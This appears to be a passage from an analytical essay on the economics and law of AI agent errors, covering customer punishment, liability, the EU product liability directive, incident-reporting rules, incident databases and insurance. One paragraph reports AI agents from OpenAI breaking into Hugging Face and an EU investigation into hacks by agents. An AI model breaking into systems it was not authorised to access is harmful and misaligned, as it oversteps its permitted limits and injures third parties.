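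The two sides also disagreed about what to conclude from weak evidence. Polinsky and Shavell took the failure to find an effect of liability on accidents as a sign that any effect was small, while Goldberg and Zipursky thought it showed how little research existed. They cited two earlier reviews that had left the question open, and a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter in which executives of large firms reported that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though the executives found the law's signals confusing. Goldberg and Zipursky added that if liability and regulation do the same job, that is as good a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish liability. They also thought that anyone injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whatever the effect on safety.

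The dispute is narrower for AI agents because Polinsky and Shavell accept that market forces are weak when harms are small and hard to trace, and don't work at all when the victims are strangers to the firm. Their case for doing without liability therefore doesn't cover many of an AI agent's errors, and is strongest for those that are serious, visible and widely reported. But the errors that customers overlook may not reach court either, since people don't sue over losses they haven't noticed, and few sue over $100.

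### Too much punishment

In the third case of the example, where 80% of blaming customers leave, the airline loses $126 for each error that costs a customer $100. It would therefore pay $110,000 for a check that prevented $100,000 of harm, and its customers would eventually pay for the check through higher fares. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* makes the general point that customers benefit from extra safety only if they value it more than the price increase.

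A more serious worry is that harsh punishment could delay AI systems that are safer than the people they replace. Suppose the airline's staff make 1,000 errors a year and an AI agent would make 600, each costing the customer $100. The switch would spare customers $40,000 of harm. But if 80% of blaming customers leave after an AI agent's error and only 20% after an employee's, then

staff: 1,000 × $54 = $54,000

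AI agent: 600 × $126 = $75,600.

The airline loses $21,600 more with the safer option. For the agent to come out ahead on errors alone, it would have to make fewer than 43% as many as the staff ($54 ÷ $126). It would also come out ahead if customers punished both equally, even at $126 per error, so the difference in punishment causes the delay, not the severity.

This worry seems small for customer service. The airline would still switch if the agent saved it more than $21,600 in wages, which a working agent probably would. In most of the laboratory studies, people also judged a firm no more harshly after an algorithm's error than after a person's, though Kuanr and colleagues' experiments on bookings are an exception.

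The worry is more realistic for driving, since people in the Cardiff and De Freitas experiments mostly judged the self-driving car more harshly than the ordinary one. A robotaxi firm also differs from the airline because the human errors it prevents were never its own. Even if its cars crash half as often as private drivers, it pays for its own crashes and earns nothing for the crashes it prevents. This would not matter if private drivers bore the full cost of the harm they cause, since rides and driving would then both be priced correctly. But if drivers bear only part of that cost, even a penalty equal to the harm the robotaxis cause puts the safer car at a disadvantage.

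There is no direct evidence that fear of punishment has delayed an AI system that would have reduced harm. General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise is the nearest case, but it had several other causes.

### Two firms behind one agent

The analysis so far assumes that the firm serving the customer decides how safe the AI agent is. In practice, that firm shares the decision with the developer of the underlying model. The firm decides what the agent may do, keeps the documents it consults up to date and chooses when a person takes over, while the developer decides how reliable the model is. Research on how customers' punishment divides between the two in real markets is still largely theoretical.

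Splitting the blame between firms can remove the incentive to pay for safety. In the 35% case, the airline loses $72 per error and buys the $60,000 check. If customers put half the blame on the developer, each firm would lose $36 per error and neither would buy the check alone, although together they would gain from it. They could share the cost, but only if they agreed on whose fault the errors were.

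More often, customers deal only with the deployer, and the developer loses money only if the deployer buys less from it or demands a lower price. In the PocketOS case, the chain ran from the car rental firm through PocketOS and Cursor to Anthropic. Suppose an error costs the rental firm $72 and each supplier loses half as much as the firm it supplies. PocketOS then loses $36, Cursor $18 and Anthropic $9.

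The developer may still be able to fix the fault most cheaply. Suppose ten airlines use the same model, and each could prevent 1,000 errors with its own $60,000 check, for a total of $600,000. The developer could prevent all 10,000 errors for $200,000, or $20 per error. It will not do so if it loses only $9 per error. The airlines would be willing to pay $20,000 each, but each would prefer the others to pay because all of them would benefit from the improved model.

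The developer could recover the cost by charging more for a more reliable model, as Klein and Leffler's honest firm does, but only if deployers could tell that it was more reliable. Dave and colleagues' simulation illustrates the difficulty. Its customers choose models partly by published test scores, and in the later part of a run the tests give safety less weight than customers' needs do. A developer that sets its spending by the scores therefore spends too little on safety. The weights are modelled on the tests of 2023, so the simulation does not estimate the size of the problem.

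In other respects, repeat custom should work better between deployers and developers than between passengers and airlines. An airline has records of thousands of its agent's conversations, so it can notice patterns that no single passenger could see, and it can test a rival model on the same questions before it switches. Klein and Leffler cite research by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who found that businesses rarely rely on formal contracts or threats of legal action in their dealings with one another, and keep their promises mainly because they don't want to lose future business. But MacLeod, reviewing the research on incomplete contracts, found that the efficiency of repeat purchase is very sensitive to the characteristics of the good or service.

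Even a well-informed deployer presses the developer to fix only the errors that cost the deployer money. In the example, the airline loses $133.50 from a false promise and $10.50 from a false refusal. It will complain to the developer about the first and may not measure the second. A developer that listened to its deployers would then build an agent that rarely promised refunds it shouldn't but often refused refunds it should have given.

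## What firms change after a failure, and what law and insurance add

In theory, firms fix the failures that cost them money and neglect the rest. Public records of AI incidents show a little of what firms do in practice, but mostly what they announce. The largest study of these records, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), covers 9,705 entries from three public databases, each represented by one news article. The researchers had a language model list the actions that followed each incident. The model found such actions in 6,902 entries, and the researchers sorted 6,893 of these into 32 types of response.

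The table gives the share of classified entries with each kind of response. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest share among the three databases, and one entry can appear in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators acted | 34–45% |
| Somebody investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| The firm restricted or withdrew the system | 20–25% |
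| Someone paid compensation, or the product lost access to a market | 13–16% |
| Training or support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
| The firm denied responsibility or refused to act | 3–4% |

The table's figures are shares of what journalists reported. Journalists cover lawsuits but not corrected help pages, so the table can't show how many firms fixed their systems. It also doesn't separate promises from actions. One article on the Moffatt case reported that Air Canada would update its chatbot but did not grant the refund. Some changes don't last. After errors in its AI-written articles, the technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop producing such articles, but in February journalists reported that it was preparing to start again.

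It is also hard to say how many firms did nothing. The model labeled 2,803 entries (29%) "No mitigation taken", but its instructions also required that label for articles that described no AI incident. The share was 5% in one database and 35% in another, which probably reflects what the databases collect more than how firms behave.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found a higher rate of withdrawal, with 57.5% of 480 incidents involving the recall, suspension or removal of a system, usually after outside pressure. The study excluded scams and deliberate misuse, where there is often no product to withdraw, and identified withdrawals by keyword search, which may also pick up calls for a recall that never happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which studied 962 incidents, found that an identifiable responsible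 party did not necessarily mean more accountability.

### Whether punished firms spend more on safety

No published study appears to have tracked whether firms that lost customers or market value over an AI failure later spent more on testing or oversight. The nearest evidence is a study, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, of nearly 1,300 controversies over diversity at 315 American companies between 2008 and 2022. Afterwards, the companies increased their hiring of women and people of colour by only 0.8%, on a baseline of 58%. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (2025), they also published more about diversity and set more targets, but neither was correlated with hiring. Firms that improved their diversity made up for the fall in their share price.

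The comparison with AI is loose, since correcting a refund rule is much easier than changing whom a company hires. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which new wording cost a firm far less than preventing errors. *Treating the Symptoms or the Cause*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, examines whether firms respond to data breaches by seeking cybersecurity specialists or people who protect the firm's image and handle lawsuits. A study of AI failures could similarly compare recruitment of testers with recruitment of press officers.

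### What liability adds to lost custom

In the earlier example, the airline skipped a check costing $60 per error prevented because, when 20% of blaming customers left, it lost only $54 of the $100 that each error cost. Liability adds to that loss

share of customers who notice × share of those who claim × cost of a claim.

If 40% of customers notice the error, a tenth of those claim, and each claim costs the airline $250 in damages and fees, liability adds $10 per error. This raises the airline's loss to $64, so it buys the check. For the loss to reach the full $100, 46% of the customers who noticed would have to claim, which is unlikely.

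Compensation can also reduce the business a firm loses, which offsets part of what it pays out. Suppose the law makes the airline pay $40 to every customer who notices an error, and half of those who would have left now stay. The payments cost $16 per error, but the airline keeps $12 of business it would have lost. Its loss per error rises only to $58, so it still skips the check, although its customers are better off.

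Strangers harmed by a firm can't take their business elsewhere, so nearly all of the firm's incentive to prevent that harm has to come from liability. Liability gives too little incentive when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. That is why the $2 million start-up had no reason to spend $100,000 to halve its 1% risk of causing $50 million of harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell, who co-wrote the case against product liability, analysed this as the judgment-proof problem.

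One remedy is to make a richer firm liable for what a poorer one cannot pay. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury collects the other $99,000 from a defendant who is also only 1% at fault. If an airline had to pay whatever its start-up supplier could not, the precaution would save the airline 0.5% × $48 million = $240,000, so it would have good reason to pay for the precaution or find a safer supplier.

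The rule is harsh on a firm that did little wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues propose it only for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If each firm pays only its own share, the victim bears whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay.

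### Who answers for an agent's words and acts

An AI system can't be legally at fault, so American courts have to trace its errors to a person or a company. When the AI has only produced words, they have generally held whoever relied on it responsible. The tribunal in Moffatt held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a New York case in which a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a California case in which two law firms had to pay the other side $31,000.

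When an agent spends a customer's money, who bears the loss may depend on whether the customer gave permission. According to Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026), European payment firms must in many cases refund payments that the customer did not properly authorise, and authorisation requires the customer's consent. It is debatable whether someone who tells an agent to book a cheap flight has consented to the expensive one it buys. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If they do, the agent's provider risks little except losing their business.

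An agent can also harm people who never chose to deal with it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a related debate about harm during testing, before there is any deployer or customer.

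### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Manufacturers are liable for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. The directive defines software as a product. Its recitals, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, extend this to software that runs in the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker also counts as a manufacturer, so a firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand can't avoid liability by blaming the developer. This may also apply to an airline with a branded chatbot.

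The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim.

| Failure caused by a defect | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Yes | Injury counts, and the victim need not be a customer |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes | The data were private |
| An agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No | The data were professional, and a firm cannot claim |
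| A chatbot misstates a refund rule | No | The customer lost only money |

The rules are therefore strongest when strangers are injured, which is when firms have the least fear of losing customers. Someone in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. Harmful advice is a harder case, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. If a chatbot's medical advice made someone ill, the company could argue that the information, not the software, was at fault.

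Several provisions help people who can't inspect an AI system. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company can't exclude this liability by contract. It also remains liable for missing safety updates as long as it controls the software, which gives it a reason to keep spending on safety after the sale.

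If the liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme solves the part of the judgment-proof problem that leaves victims uncompensated, but if every firm in the industry paid the same levy to fund it, a careless start-up would have no more reason to take care.

Not every member state has put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known public progress. Germany passed its law on October 8, but Austria had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A separate directive on AI liability, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, will not fill the gaps. Stanciuc reports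 that in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough.

### How customers learn of a failure

Lost business and lawsuits both depend on people knowing that something went wrong. In the example, 20% of the customers who blamed the airline left, but this cost it only $24 per error because only 40% of the victims noticed. If the airline had to tell every victim and 20% of them left, lost business would rise to $60 per error and the total loss from $54 to $90, so requiring disclosure would by itself make the check worth buying.

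Existing reporting rules do little of this for ordinary errors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
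| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a frontier model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours.

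The two state laws bind developers of the most advanced models, and the AI Act's duty concerns high-risk systems. None of them covers an airline whose chatbot invents a refund rule. European data protection law would require the airline to notify the authorities within 72 hours of a leak of passengers' personal data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also imposed cybersecurity reporting duties on makers of digital products since September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Neither law would require the airline to report that its chatbot had given passengers the wrong refund deadline, even if it had misinformed ten thousand of them.

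Without a new law, the pressure on an ordinary deployer comes from journalists, customers with screenshots, and courts that order it to hand over records. Contracts between firms could help. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their agreements with software suppliers cover information sharing, and a large deployer could insist that its developer report faults found at other customers.

A duty to report can also backfire if it covers only the errors a firm knows about, since the firm can then avoid reports by not looking for errors. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. It is too early to judge whether this works. Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents they considered serious enough to need one, but the incidents go back to 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act,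 and the press may not cover a report made to an authority.

### What public databases miss

Public incident databases partly make up for the lack of mandatory reports, but they depend on media coverage and volunteers. In Mumtaz and colleagues' sample, outsiders such as users, journalists and researchers discovered 95% of the incidents. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported only 38.3% of incidents and internal automated monitors caught the rest. The databases evidently contain few of the failures that firms find and fix themselves.

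Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is associated with much better compliance. By their measure, 87.5% of the incidents that firms detected themselves at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they scored monitoring partly on how each incident came to light, so much of the gap results from the scoring method. Firms detected only 24 of the incidents themselves.

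The databases also can't provide error rates, because nobody records how many conversations went well. A rise in entries may mean more failures, more use of AI or more volunteers. Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a fault that recurs, or that harms many people through one model, is one incident or many. A chatbot that repeats a false rule to ten thousand people could count as one incident or ten thousand. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other dangerous industries use to find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

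### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular premium, and whether it makes a firm more careful depends on how the insurer sets that premium. Suppose a large firm runs the agent, with a 1% chance that it causes $50 million of harm. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, full insurance would cost $500,000. The $100,000 precaution halves the risk, so an insurer that could verify the firm had taken it would charge $250,000, and the firm would save $150,000 after paying for the precaution. If the insurer could not tell careful firms from careless ones, it would charge them all the same, and the firm would have no financial reason to take the precaution.

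The owners of the $2 million start-up would not buy the policy, because the premium is $500,000 and without insurance they expect to lose only 1% × $2 million = $20,000. Insurance can therefore help with the judgment-proof problem only if the law, or a customer such as the airline, requires it. The insurer would then have $50 million at stake, which would give it a reason the owners lack to inspect the agent.

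Insurers have also begun to treat AI separately from other risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, which gives a company large enough to pay a stronger incentive to prevent failures but may leave a small company's victims with nothing. Reed Smith advises firms to look for such exclusions and to review their product liability, cyber and professional cover, because the European directive also makes them liable for lost data and psychological injury.

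New policies cover some of what the old ones leave out. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy gives the buyer a reason to have its agent tested and the insurer a benchmark for setting the price. But if an agent was wrong 5% of the time in the assessment and still is, the firm pays for those errors. Insurers seldom publish what individual firms pay, so outsiders can't easily tell whether firms with safer agents pay lower premiums.

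Liability insurance pays damages and legal costs, but it does not usually cover the revenue a firm loses when customers leave. Most policies also have a deductible, so an airline that refunds passengers $30 at a time would probably never make a claim.
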